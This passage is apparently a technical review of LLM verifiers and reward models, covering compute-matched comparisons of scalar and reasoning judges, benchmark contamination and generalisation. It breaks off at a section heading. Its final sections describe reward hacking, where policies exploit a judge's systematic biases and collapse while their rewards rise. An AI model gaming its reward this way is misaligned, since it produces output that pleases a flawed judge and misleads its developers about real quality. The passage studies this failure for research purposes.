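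They also worked out how to split a compute budget C when a system uses a verifier. For Llama 3.1 8B, the best number of solutions grows as C^0.57 and the best number of checks per solution as C^0.39. A budget ten times as large should therefore go towards about 3.7 times as many solutions, with 2.5 times as many checks of each. The gap between the exponents is wider for Qwen2.5 7B (0.75 and 0.32) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.69 and 0.43), so even more of the extra compute should go towards solutions. Total compute is nearly proportional to the number of solutions times the number of checks per solution, so each pair of exponents should add up to about 1. The sums are 0.96, 1.07 and 1.12, which gives a rough idea of the error in the fits.

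This design puts the verifier at a disadvantage because the system picks the single solution with the highest score. It ignores how many other solutions reached the same answer, which is the information that makes voting effective.

### Combining votes with verifier scores

In *Heimdall*, Shi and Jin (2025) keep both kinds of information. Heimdall is a 32B reasoning verifier trained by reinforcement learning to judge maths solutions, with a reward of +1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong verdict. Shi and Jin left out problems whose sampled solutions were all right or all wrong, because a verifier could learn to judge those by how hard the problem looks. During training, its accuracy on solutions to AIME 2024 rose from 62.5% to 94.5%, and voting over many checks raised it to 97.5%. They used AIME 2024 to choose the final version, so AIME 2025 is the fairer test. Heimdall's accuracy with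 voting levels off at 96.0% on AIME 2025.

Their method of choosing an answer, pessimistic verification, groups the solutions by final answer and gives each answer a the score

score(a) = r_a − α × ln(NM) / (N_a M + 1)

Here N_a is the number of solutions that end in answer a, r_a is their average verdict, N is the total number of solutions, and M is the number of checks per solution. The second term penalizes answers with little evidence behind them. When α is zero, only the verdicts count, and when it is very large, the method becomes majority voting.

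Suppose a solver writes 32 solutions, a verifier checks each one once, and α is 0.5. Fourteen solutions give answer A, ten give B, one gives C, and the other seven each give a different answer and get low scores.

| Answer | Solutions | Average score | Total score | Penalty | Score after penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14 | 0.50 | 7.0 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| B | 10 | 0.80 | 8.0 | 0.16 | 0.64 |
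| C | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.11 |

Majority voting picks A. Best-of-32 picks C, if no other solution scores above 0.98. Pessimistic verification picks B, a common answer that the verifier also scores highly. Weighted voting, a simpler method that adds up the scores for each answer, also picks B.

More checks of each solution shrink the penalty. With 64 checks and the α of 0.1 that Shi and Jin use, the penalty for C would be about 0.01, so an answer that appears only once can win if the verifier keeps approving it.

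The test used AIME 2025 problems, with DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B as the solver. A single attempt succeeds 54.2% of the time, and majority voting levels off at 70%. Pessimistic verification reaches 70.0% with 16 times the compute of one attempt. It reaches 83.3% with 256 solutions and 64 checks of each, a total of 16,640 generated responses per problem. At that score it solves 25 of the 30 problems, compared with 21 for majority voting.

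On another three problems, at least one of the 256 solutions was correct, but the system failed to choose it. Four problems had only one correct solution in 256, and Heimdall picked it out on one of them. The three problems it missed needed spatial reasoning, which Shi and Jin describe as a weakness of the model they started from. Like Singhi and colleagues, they also found that the number of solutions should grow faster than the number of checks as the budget increases.

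### A 1.5B scalar verifier against Heimdall

Pessimistic verification works with any verifier that returns a score, including one that uses little compute. Montgomery and colleagues used it to compare their 1.5B scalar verifier with Heimdall, keeping the same 32B solver. Heimdall, the reasoning judge, is the larger verifier here, whereas the usual claim is about small reasoning judges and larger scalar models.

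Generating 32 solutions to an AIME 2025 problem takes 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs. By the figures given earlier, checking all 32 takes 4.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs with the scalar verifier, less than generating one more solution. With a single Heimdall check of each, it takes 3.1 × 10¹⁶, about as much as generating 50 more.

The table shows accuracy with 32 solutions and the scalar verifier. LiveBench Math is a separate collection of maths questions.

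| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench Math | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Best-of-32 | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Weighted voting | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

On its own, the scalar verifier does worse than majority voting on all three maths tests, by 5.8 points on AIME 2025. Best-of-N picks the solution with the highest score, so every wrong solution is another chance for a large scoring mistake to decide the answer. Suppose the verifier scores 5% of wrong solutions higher than any correct one. The chance of at least one such mistake is about 10% with two wrong solutions, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. Generating more solutions can therefore lower best-of-N's accuracy, and Montgomery and colleagues saw its accuracy level off and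 then fall.

Combining scores with votes removes most of this risk, because a wrong answer then needs several high scores to win. Pessimistic verification beats majority voting by 0.8 to 2.5 points on all four tests, using about 2% more compute. The 2.5-point gain on AIME 2025 is less than one problem, but pessimistic verification also does better on the other three tests, and the four have 596 questions in total.

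Heimdall also uses pessimistic verification here, so the comparison shows which verifier gives more accuracy for the same total compute. The scalar verifier leads by 6.1 points at 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOPs and by 2.5 at 10¹⁶. Heimdall overtakes it at about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ if it checks each solution twice, its best setting. That budget covers about 34 solutions with scalar checks, or 8 or 9 solutions with two Heimdall checks each. At lower budgets, Heimdall often has no correct solution to choose from because so few are generated. At higher budgets, better checking improves accuracy more than extra solutions do, since those add little. If Heimdall checks each solution only once, the scalar verifier stays ahead up to 128 solutions.

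These results seem less favourable to Heimdall than Shi and Jin's 70.0% at 16 times the compute of one attempt. Part of the difference comes from the solver's single-attempt accuracy, which is 2.3 points lower in Montgomery and colleagues' runs, where solutions were limited to 16,000 tokens. Another part may come from how compute is measured. Shi and Jin count a solution and a check equally, but by Montgomery and colleagues' count a check takes about 1.5 times as much compute as a solution.

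### Waiting time

With two checks per solution, Heimdall takes roughly 2,000 times as long as the scalar verifier, but this makes little difference to the point at which Heimdall overtakes it. The crossover comes at 22.5 minutes, enough time for about 30 solutions with scalar checks or about seven with two Heimdall checks each. These numbers are close to those at the FLOP crossover because the solver also writes long texts. It takes nearly 24 minutes to produce 32 solutions, and a faster verifier doesn't shorten that time.

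Montgomery and colleagues' most striking figure is the scalar system's 15.3-point lead over Heimdall at equal time. That lead applies at 13.8 minutes, which by their timings is how long it takes to generate one solution and have Heimdall check it twice. With only one solution, Heimdall has nothing to choose between, so its system's accuracy is the solver's 51.9%. Adding 15.3 gives 67.2%, a plausible score for the scalar system, which can generate 16 solutions in the same time. Two minutes later, when Heimdall has four solutions to choose from, the lead is down to 2.8 points.

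Generating one solution on a single chip takes 273 seconds, and generating four takes only 288 because they are batched. A server that already handles many requests would have less spare capacity, so the times for small numbers of solutions might differ considerably there.

### When the scalar verifier is larger than the solver

The 2% overhead depends on the sizes of the two models. A scalar verifier that reads everything the solver writes increases the compute per solution by roughly the ratio of its parameter count to the solver's, so a 1.5B verifier would add about 5% to a 32B solver. Montgomery and colleagues' verifier adds less because it reads only the final write-up. Leaving out the solver's long reasoning also made the verifier more accurate.

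When the verifier is larger than the solver, checking takes most of the compute. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (Fadeeva, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a 1.5B solver with the 7B Qwen scalar model that scores each step. Generating five solutions to a MATH problem took 9.1 trillion FLOPs, and scoring them took another 43 trillion. Majority voting over 25 solutions would take slightly less than that total.

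| Method | FLOPs per MATH problem (trillions) | MATH | Average over five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting, 5 solutions | 9.1 | 75.2 | 53.0 |
| Majority voting, 25 solutions | 44.6 | 76.5 | 56.2 |
| Weighted voting, 5 solutions | 52.0 | 78.0 | 54.5 |
| Weighted voting, 25 solutions | 253.1 | 80.5 | 59.4 |

At about the same compute, the verifier wins by 1.5 points on MATH, which is closely related to its training data, but loses by 1.7 points on average. So even a scalar verifier, which generates no text, can lose at equal compute as a reasoning verifier can, if it is large enough compared with the solver.

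### The comparison that is still missing

None of these studies compares a small reasoning judge with a larger scalar model at equal compute on fixed solutions. Singhi and colleagues use a judge of the same size as the solver and no scalar model. Montgomery and colleagues compare a small scalar verifier with a large reasoning one. *Rethinking Optimal Verification Granularity for Compute-Efficient Test-Time Scaling* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) matches FLOPs between verifiers of different sizes, but both are scalar. A 7B model that scored every second step did better than a 1.5B model that scored every step only at high budgets. GenPRM and ThinkPRM, the reasoning verifiers for maths steps, were tested on fixed solutions but not against a scalar model with the same compute.

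The distinction matters because a small judge could lose to majority voting and still be a better use of compute than a large scalar model. Extra votes are not an option when the solutions already exist or when there is no common answer to count.

Montgomery and colleagues' FLOP counts imply that the scalar verifier reads roughly 4,300 tokens per solution and that Heimdall processes roughly 15,000 per check. If compute grows in proportion to parameters, a 72B scalar verifier would need roughly 2.0 × 10¹⁶ FLOPs to score 32 solutions. A 7B reasoning verifier that wrote as much as Heimdall would need about 0.7 × 10¹⁶ to check each solution once, so it could check each one nearly three times before it used more compute than the 72B model. For solutions shorter than about 1,200 tokens, the 72B model would use less compute than even one written check by the 7B model. The counts don't measure how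 accurate a 7B verifier would be on AIME problems.

### Tasks where votes don't work

Two correct programs rarely match word for word, so a system can't choose one by counting which appears most often. Without another way to choose, generating more programs doesn't help, so the case for using compute on checking is much stronger.

In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) studied this case with models that check their own code. When the model scores each program separately, it often gives most of them top marks. In one example, 12 of 16 programs received ten out of ten, and the system chose one that was too slow to pass. They instead had the model compare programs in pairs and mark both, with a wide gap between the marks counting for more than a narrow one. After every program has had a few comparisons, the system uses its remaining comparisons on pairs with similar scores.

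With 64 model calls, counting both solutions and checks, Qwen3-4B solves about 45% of coding problems with paired comparisons and about 33% with separate scores. GPT-OSS-20B solves 40.2% of hard problems in a single attempt and 63.9% with 16 programs and 48 comparisons. The gains are smaller for repairing real software. Of 300 reported bugs, Gemini 2.5 Flash fixed 26.3% with its first patch, 28.3% when it scored eight patches separately and 33.3% when it compared them.

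Counting calls understates the compute used by the paired method, since each comparison processes two programs while scoring them separately takes one program per call. But the 12-point gap at 64 calls is large, and it comes from a 4B model using its checks better, without a larger verifier. Singh and colleagues did not test whether a scalar model trained on code would choose as well with less compute.

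### Matched budgets in 2026

Compute can also go towards letting the solver think longer before it answers, rather than towards voting or checking. *Think Again or Think Longer?* (2026) found that checking selected answers was the best way to recover from a weak first attempt, but that a longer first attempt gave more accuracy per unit of compute on the maths problems tested. A capable verifier may also do better as the solver. In tests on questions about videos, *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) found that when checking didn't help, having the verifier answer the question directly used less compute and was more accurate. Checking helped only when voting left room for improvement and the verifier was clearly stronger than the solver and came from a different model family.

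Gupta, Slivinski and colleagues (2026), in *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?*, tested a more elaborate kind of checking. One model rewrites the solver's answer as a chain of small steps, each supported by a calculation, a citation or a given fact. Other models judge the steps, and the system either certifies the answer or declines to give one. The strongest version of the system uses Qwen3-14B as solver and judge and GPT-OSS-20B to rewrite the answers. On 100 GPQA questions, it certified 35% of attempts, and 87.6% of the certified answers were right, compared with 56.3% of the solver's first answers.

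A system that can decline hard questions will look more accurate than one that answers everything. Gupta and colleagues therefore added the same option to voting, which answers only when enough solutions agree. They also matched the token budgets. The verification system writes an average of 44,761 tokens per question and reads 71,628, while generating one solution takes 5,284 written tokens and 795 read tokens. Eight solutions roughly match the system's written tokens, and 19 match its total.

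When all eight solutions had to agree, voting also answered 35% of the questions, and 82.9% of its answers were right. The verification system's lead was 4.8 points (95% interval −8.2 to 18.5), so the test doesn't show which method is better. With 19 solutions, the result depends on how voting treats the ones that stop without an answer. If voting ignores them, it can answer 47% of the questions, with 85.1% of its answers right. If it counts them as disagreement, its strictest setting answers 28%, with 82.1% right.

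The best result for voting also depends on how solutions without an answer are counted. With 30 solutions, which take 1.57 times the verification system's total tokens, voting answered 41% of the questions and got 92.7% of those right when solutions without an answer were ignored. When they were counted as disagreement, it answered 35% and got 82.9% of those right, the same as with eight solutions.

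Matching tokens is also less exact than matching FLOPs, because the two models in the verification system use different amounts of compute per token. Much of the system's budget did not go toward judging. In a separate run on 100 problems with a 14B model, 88 problems ran to completion, and 52 of those failed because the rewriting model couldn't produce a valid chain of steps for the judges to read. A better rewriting model might let the system answer more questions with the same number of tokens, so failed rewriting may explain its tie with voting as much as the limits of checking do.

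## Judges tested away from their training data

A comparison at equal compute is still unfair if one model trained on data that resembles the test. A small judge trained on similar items can match a large general model on a benchmark but do worse than it on new tasks. Scalar models can also benefit from this overlap, and the best-documented case involves them.

### What one source of training data is worth

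Liu and colleagues retrained their 27B judge without the preference pairs built from MATH. It lost 3.0 points on RewardBench, and a 16B version lost 5.5. The 27B loss may be slightly smaller than reported, because the published category scores for the retrained judge average 83.6 rather than the reported 83.0.

The 27B judge loses about three points without the MATH pairs, roughly as much as it gains from voting. Its score rises from 85.2 with one random sample to 88.5 with 32, a gain of 3.3 points, or 2.5 points over the 86.0 it scores when it always takes the most probable token. With 32 votes, it about matches the team's 671B version, which scores 88.4. A three-point loss would put it behind, unless the larger model also depended on the MATH pairs.

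Liu and colleagues read the result as evidence of generalisation, because the maths data helped most outside maths. The 27B judge did lose far more on Chat Hard than on Reasoning, and it lost 2.7 points on Safety but gained 2.0 on Chat. The 16B judge fits this reading less well, because it lost 10.9 points on Chat Hard but also 7.8 on Safety and 7.5 on Reasoning.

Liu and colleagues apparently did not replace the MATH pairs they removed with other pairs, so some of the loss may come from having less data. They also didn't retrain a scalar model without the MATH pairs, so the test doesn't show whether reasoning judges depend on such data more or less than scalar models do.

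### Test prompts in public preference data

In September 2024, Skywork AI released about 80,000 preference pairs and two scalar models trained on them, one of which ranked first on RewardBench. In *MagPie RewardBench Contamination*, Nathan Lambert searched the pairs for prompts that shared a run of at least seven words with a RewardBench prompt. He found matches for 673 of the benchmark's 2,985 items, including 530 maths or coding items, which make up more than a third of the Reasoning category.

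Most of the overlap came from Magpie Ultra, a synthetic dataset. The Magpie method gives a chat model an empty conversation, and the model writes the user's question. Lambert suspects that the model used here, Llama 3.1 405B, had seen some of the test prompts in training and reproduced them, so the overlap may have arisen without anyone copying the benchmark.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Skywork-Reward*, ran Lambert's script on their own data and on two other public datasets.

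| Preference data | RewardBench prompts with a match | Training prompts with a match |
|---|---|---|
| Preference 700K | 800 | 15,349 |
| Nectar | 381 | 2,394 |
| Skywork, first release | 673 | 5,402 |
| Skywork, cleaned release | 460 | 445 |

The cleaned release drops the matching pairs only from Magpie Ultra. This removes 92% of the matching training prompts, but about two-thirds of the affected RewardBench prompts still have a match in the data.

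After retraining on the cleaned data, the 8B model's score rose from 92.5 to 93.1 and the 27B model's from 93.8 to 94.3. Their Reasoning scores also rose, by 0.5 and 2.0 points, even though most of the overlap was in that category. Removing every remaining match made almost no further difference. A likely reason is that only the prompts overlapped. Llama 3.1 405B wrote the Magpie Ultra responses and another reward model chose the better one, so the training pairs didn't show which response is marked correct in RewardBench.

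General resemblance between the training data and the benchmark seems to matter more than shared prompts. Liu, Zeng and colleagues also trained the same 8B base model on Preference 700K, which matches more RewardBench prompts than the Skywork data do. It scored only 86.9 on RewardBench and 67.3 on the Chat Hard section, where the Skywork version scored 87.3. The Skywork data include about 8,500 pairs in which the worse response looks well written but contains a specific error, as in many Chat Hard items. Further filtering later raised the 27B model to 96.3. The team held that version back, partly because they couldn't tell whether the gain reflected better judgment or overfitting to RewardBench.

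The Skywork data have been used on both sides of the comparison. The RewardBench scores given earlier for the two original Skywork models, 92.5 and 93.8, predate the cleaning of the data. Liu and colleagues used the cleaned release for their 27B reasoning judge and its scalar baselines, and *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) used it to train a 70B scalar baseline.

### A scalar model that relied on a template

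Skywork's second generation of scalar models is harder to check because the team did not release the training data. In *Open-Data Reward Model Evaluations are Dead*, Zhilin Wang (2025) looked for indirect evidence in JudgeBench, whose knowledge questions end with an instruction to repeat the answer letter five times, as in "KKKKK". Wang deleted the instruction and the repeated letters. Each response still contained its answer, so a model that judged correctness should have reached the same verdicts.

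| Skywork scalar model (8B) | Original | Without the repeated letters | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, second generation, 40 million pairs | 80.5 | 66.9 | 13.6 |
| Llama 3.1, second generation | 74.7 | 70.1 | 4.6 |
| Qwen3, second generation | 69.5 | 63.6 | 5.9 |
| Llama 3.1, first release | 58.5 | 53.0 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.1, cleaned release | 59.7 | 53.9 | 5.8 |

The model trained on 40 million pairs lost 21 of the 154 items, or 13.6 points, and fell behind a related model trained on 26 million. The edit lowered every model's score by about five points, so only the other eight or so points suggest unusual reliance on the template. Wang calls the test imperfect and doesn't claim that it proves the benchmark was in the training data.

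The 8B scalar model that nearly matched Wu and colleagues' hybrid judge earlier was the Qwen3 version. Its drop on this test is ordinary, so the test gives no particular reason to discount its earlier score, though nobody outside the team can check its training data for other kinds of overlap.

### Why reasoning might carry over

Reasoning judges are likely to cope better than scalar models with unfamiliar tasks. A scalar model learns to score responses from preference pairs, and it can use any feature that predicts the preferred response in them, such as length, tone or a boxed answer. A reasoning judge can solve the problem itself or check each response against the request. The base model learned those skills from far more text than any preference dataset contains, and they still apply when the prompts change.

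Mahan, Phung and colleagues made this case early in *Generative Reward Models* (2024), training every type of model from Llama 3.1 8B on the same pairs. In the first experiment, the pairs came from UltraFeedback, a collection of 61,000 general comparisons. The scalar model, an answer-only judge and the best reasoning judge all scored about 73% to 74% on held-out pairs. On RewardBench, the reasoning judge scored 81.9, the answer-only judge scored 78.9, and the scalar model scored lower than both.

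The second experiment used UltraInteract, which covers maths, code and logic, and produced a much larger gap. On held-out pairs, the scalar model and the answer-only judge scored about 94%, ahead of the reasoning judge's 90.2%. The order reversed on RewardBench's Reasoning category, where the reasoning judge scored 87.2, the answer-only judge scored 70.8, and the scalar model did worse than guessing. Llama 3.1 8B, with no preference training, scored 76.6 on the same category when simply prompted to reason before its verdict.

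Part of the reasoning judge's advantage comes from voting, because its scores use 32 votes per item. In the UltraFeedback experiment, voting added 3.8 points on RewardBench. Without it, the reasoning judge would score about 78.1, slightly below the answer-only judge. In the UltraInteract experiment, voting added 4.9 points across RewardBench, far less than the judge's 16-point lead in the Reasoning category.

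If each judgment of a 1,000-token item takes 250 tokens, 32 votes with the input cached make the 8B judge process about nine times as many tokens as the scalar model reads. A scalar model of about 72B could read the item with the same compute. Mahan and colleagues tested only 8B models, so their results support a claim about generalisation at equal model size, but not at equal compute.

### Reasoning judges that overfit

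Mahan and colleagues' other reasoning judges generalised much less well. Their best judge learned from its own judgments, in training that favoured those with the right verdict. Another judge learned to imitate explanations that a model had written after seeing the right verdict. This second judge matched the best one on held-out pairs in both experiments, but did worse than the untrained model on RewardBench. Mahan and colleagues suspect that the explanations differed too much from what the judge would have written itself.

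Testing on held-out pairs can miss the problem. In a further test, Llama 3.1 70B wrote the first round of explanations, and the 8B judge then went through more rounds on its own. Its score on held-out UltraFeedback pairs slipped only from 70.5 to 70.1 to 69.6, while its RewardBench score fell from 77.1 to 68.8 to 63.4.

Even the best reasoning judge got worse outside the subjects it trained on. Training on maths, code and logic lowered its score on the rest of RewardBench from 78.0 to 75.0. Reasoning may help a judge mainly by preserving more of the base model's existing ability than preference training without reasoning does.

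Liu and colleagues trained two 27B scalar models as baselines from the same base as their judge, one that scores each response separately and one that compares the two responses. The results suggest that a judge's advantage over scalar models can be limited to safety.

| 27B model | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | RMB helpfulness, pairs | RMB harmlessness, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, separate scores | 86.2 | 75.7 | 89.8 | 83.0 | 51.0 |
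| Scalar, compares the pair | 86.8 | 52.3 | 92.0 | 83.3 | 55.5 |
| Reasoning judge, one judgment | 78.3 | 88.0 | 83.8 | 80.5 | 76.1 |

Both scalar models beat the judge everywhere in this table except on safety and harmlessness, where they lose badly. (The published RewardBench totals for the two appear to be swapped. The category scores put the first at 87.1, just above the judge's 86.0, and the second at 81.7.)

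The judge's additional training data, rather than its written reasoning, may explain why it holds up on safety. The judge also trained on 1.07 million general instruction examples, which the scalar models apparently did not get. Without those examples, an earlier version of the judge fell from 84.5 to 79.1 on RewardBench. Zhang and colleagues also found that turning on reasoning only slightly helped untrained Qwen3 judges on safety questions.

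Other tests still point to some benefit from reasoning. *GRAM* (2025) trained scalar and generative models from 3B and 8B base models on the same preference data, and the scalar models generalised less well. In *Learning Latent Reasoning Traces for Scalar Reward Models End-to-End* (2026), a scalar model fitted its training data better than a judge did but was weaker on new data. The best overall results on the new data came from a scalar model that scores responses using generated reasoning, which averaged 82.8 on RM-Bench and 72.1 on the correctness half of PPE. Reasoning can therefore help a reward model generalise even when its output is a numerical score.

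### Four verifiers across fourteen subjects

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest controlled comparison, reported in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*. They trained four kinds of verifier from the same base models: a scalar and a reasoning verifier that judge whole solutions, and one of each that judge individual steps. The main training data came from MMLU-Pro, a set of ten-choice questions in 14 subjects. Llama 3.1 8B wrote the training solutions, and Llama 3.1 70B labelled their steps. Each verifier then picked the best of several solutions by five different models.

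In maths, the results agreed with earlier work. Both reasoning verifiers beat both scalar ones, and among the scalar verifiers, checking steps worked better than judging whole solutions. Across the 14 subjects, the reasoning verifier for whole solutions was still the best, but the step-by-step reasoning verifier did worse than both scalar verifiers, which performed about equally. The pattern held with 8B and 14B base models.

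The whole-solution reasoning verifier also did best on the GPQA-Diamond science questions. On medical and legal questions, both reasoning verifiers clearly beat the scalar ones. The medical and legal questions are a moderate shift from the training data, because MMLU-Pro already includes questions on health and law.

Lee and colleagues attribute the step-by-step verifier's trouble partly to long solutions. The verifier rejects a solution at the first step it considers wrong, so each extra step is another chance to reject a good one. If it wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, it passes a sound five-step solution 90% of the time and a sound forty-step solution only 45% of the time. It also rejects solutions that recover from an early mistake.

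The training data made this worse. Lee and colleagues kept a written check only if its verdicts matched the step labels, and checks of long solutions seldom passed that filter. The verifier therefore trained mostly on short solutions and then had to judge longer ones. In maths, the filter did not cause this mismatch in length, which may explain why the same method worked there.

These findings conflict with *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey that lists transfer across domains as a strength of step-by-step reasoning verifiers. ThinkPRM's gains outside maths supported that claim, but they came from small tests. Lee and colleagues have stronger evidence, although they trained only small add-on weights (LoRA) and did not use reinforcement learning, which produced most of the strongest judges in the earlier comparisons.

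Lee and colleagues' reasoning verifiers used far more compute than their scalar ones. The whole-solution reasoning verifier took 0.0571 seconds per solution, more than 100 times the scalar verifiers' 0.0005. The reasoning verifiers averaged ten written checks per solution. If each check is as long as the solution, ten checks take about 11 times the compute of a scalar model of the same size that reads the solution once. A 14B reasoning verifier would then use as much compute as a scalar model of about 154B. Lee and colleagues recommend scalar verifiers when compute or time is tight.

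### A lead that shrinks on new data

*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) tests verifiers that check whether a formal logical statement correctly translates ordinary language. The scores below are AUROC, the probability that a verifier ranks a random correct translation above a random wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5. The generative verifiers write their verdicts as text.

| Test | Plain generative | Scalar, step by step | Scalar, whole output | Improved generative |
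|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training domain | 0.956 | 0.756 | 0.762 | 0.961 |
| FOLIO | 0.595 | 0.774 | 0.534 | 0.830 |
| ProofWriter | 0.831 | 0.774 | 0.560 | 0.842 |
| MALLS | 0.826 | 0.797 | 0.509 | 0.925 |
| ProverQA | 0.822 | 0.588 | 0.528 | 0.964 |
| ProntoQA | 0.800 | 0.630 | 0.535 | 0.915 |
| LogicNLI | 0.593 | 0.559 | 0.577 | 0.642 |

The plain generative verifier leads the step-by-step scalar model by 0.20 on the training domain. Its lead averages only 0.06 across the six new datasets, and it loses by 0.18 on FOLIO. Testing on the training domain alone would therefore have overstated its average advantage on new datasets more than threefold.

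The improved version restores most of the lead, averaging 0.17 above the step-by-step scalar model on the new datasets, but on the training domain it scores only 0.005 higher than the plain version. Differences in training can therefore make two verifiers perform very differently on new data even when they score almost the same on familiar data.

### What a clean test would hold fixed

A clean test would start the judge and the reward model from the same family and train them on the same preference pairs and any general instruction data. Choosing the base model can be difficult. *HelpSteer3-Preference* failed to train a judge from Llama 3.3 70B and succeeded only with a related 49B model that already reasoned, so its judge and its scalar models started from different models. Lee and colleagues avoided this by building their scalar verifiers from reasoning models too.

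The scalar model would then be larger than the judge, sized so that both use the same FLOPs per item, counting all of the judge's votes. Mahan et al. and Lee et al. matched the base model and the source data, but neither gave the scalar model as much compute as the judge.

The comparison would test the small reasoning judge and the larger reward model on held-out pairs and on new domains, with separate scores for each test. The new domains should include both safety and maths, since one kind of model can do well in a domain where the other fails.

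Searching for shared runs of words helps find overlap between training data and benchmarks, but it misses paraphrases and multiple-choice questions with reordered options. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) limits the risk by using only benchmarks released no earlier than a month before the base model. This makes overlap with the base model's training data less likely, but doesn't address overlap with preference data collected later. Wang recommends benchmarks whose items stay private.

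Small edits can reveal reliance on a template even when the training data are secret, as Wang's test did. *RMGAP* (2026) includes a similar check in its benchmark, measuring whether a model ranks responses the same way after the prompt is reworded. If one source of training data still looks suspiciously similar to the test, the developers can replace it with the same amount of other data, retrain both models, and see whose score drops more.

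## Small reasoning judges as the training signal

The tests so far use fixed sets of responses, but when a reward model helps train another model, the responses keep changing. The model being trained, called the policy, becomes more likely to write whatever the judge rewards, so it soon produces text unlike the judge's training and test data. If the judge overrates some kind of text, the policy can learn to produce it, a failure called reward hacking.

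### Why equally accurate judges can train different policies

Suppose two judges each pick the worse story in 20% of test pairs. The first errs at random, so the better story still wins most comparisons and the policy learns to write better stories, but more slowly. The second errs because it always prefers a story that ends with a moral, so the policy learns to end every story with one, whether or not this improves the story. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, also distinguishes random errors from systematic ones. It cites a verifier that caught 68% of wrong answers from a weak model but only 17% from a stronger one.

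An earlier paper, *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2024), found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy it trained. In *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*, also from 2024, moderately accurate reward models trained better language models than the most accurate ones did.

*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem with RRM-32B, one of the judges that beat INF-ORM on average. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored within a point of each other on three benchmarks, and each was then used to train a Qwen3-8B policy. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B improved, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed even as its rewards kept rising. Gemini 3 Pro checked whether the judges' reasons matched reference explanations. When RRM-32B picked the right response, it gave the wrong reasons 37% to 62% of the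 time, depending on the benchmark, compared with 20% to 40% for Qwen3-14B.

Lai and colleagues also trained their own judges. Rewarding an 8B judge for correct verdicts raised its RewardBench 2 accuracy from 82.7 to 89.2, but the average score of the policy trained with it fell from 58.1 to 57.6. When they rewarded the judge only if its reasons were right too, the policy scored 59.7, slightly more than the policies trained with two 14B judges that had not been trained this way (59.1 and 59.4). The policy trained with a 14B judge that had been trained this way scored 61.7.

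### Answer-only and reasoning judges in creative writing

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared reasoning judges with answer-only judges. They first fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story got more votes. This reference evaluator gives its verdict without reasoning, and it agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labelled nearly 22,000 more pairs, which the team used to train Qwen3 judges of 0.6B to 14B. The answer-only judges learned to imitate the evaluator's verdicts, while the reasoning judges were trained through GRPO, with a reward for each verdict that matched the evaluator's.

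Each judge then trained a policy by online direct preference optimisation (online DPO). The policy writes two stories for a prompt, and the judge compares them in both orders. If the verdicts cancel out, the system drops the pair. Otherwise it updates the policy to reduce

loss = −log σ(β × Δ)

Here σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x), and β is a constant, set to 0.02 in the main runs. Δ measures how strongly the policy favours the preferred story over the rejected one, relative to a frozen reference model. A wrong verdict reverses the sign of Δ and changes the gradient by β∇Δ. This change varies between pairs, so two judges with the same error rate can move the policy in different directions.

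The reference evaluator compared stories from different stages of training, and the team converted the results into Elo ratings. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance of winning a comparison.

Reasoning judges were more accurate on the fixed test at every size, as they usually were in the earlier Qwen3 comparisons. However, the policies trained with answer-only judges usually got higher ratings. The table shows the rating of the answer-only judge's policy minus that of the reasoning judge's policy, with 95% intervals. The peak is a run's highest rating, and the last column uses the average of its five highest ratings.

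| Policy | Judge | Gap at peak | Gap in top-five average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 (−134 to 49) | −19 (−59 to 25) |
| 1.7B | 4B | +113 (43 to 176) | +94 (48 to 134) |
| 4B | 0.6B | +41 (−32 to 104) | +24 (−2 to 65) |
| 4B | 1.7B | +145 (104 to 239) | +159 (133 to 214) |
| 4B | 4B | +135 (49 to 241) | +141 (93 to 189) |
| 4B | 8B | +41 (−67 to 143) | +25 (−18 to 88) |
| 4B | 14B | +269 (128 to 488) | +193 (134 to 257) |
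| 8B | 4B | +302 (158 to 573) | +243 (189 to 343) |

The answer-only judge beats the reasoning judge in seven of the eight settings, and in five of those the interval for the difference excludes zero. It loses once, with the smallest policy. Larger policies may exploit a reasoning judge's weaknesses sooner. With a 4B reasoning judge, the 8B policy peaked at about step 130 and the 4B policy at about step 320, while the two smaller policies kept improving until about step 460, near the end of training.

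In one run with a 4B reasoning judge, the judge's rating of the policy rose from 1808 to 1972 between steps 320 and 460, while the reference evaluator's rating, on a separate scale, fell from 803 to 501.

A judge can also become more accurate during its training yet train a worse policy. Raychev and colleagues saved a 4B reasoning judge at several points in its training and used each version to train a policy. The version from step 250 was right on 79.2% of test pairs and the version from step 300 on 82.3%, but the earlier version trained the better policy. The versions share the same format and training method, although this is a single experiment with fewer prompts than the main runs.

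Increasing the judge's size helped even when the judge was already larger than the policy. In a fit to all 16 runs, doubling the judge's size was associated with a gain of 136 points for answer-only judges and 116 for reasoning judges. But the gains were uneven, and the policy trained with the 8B reasoning judge was slightly better than the one trained with the 14B reasoning judge.

### A 14B answer-only judge and an 8B reasoning judge

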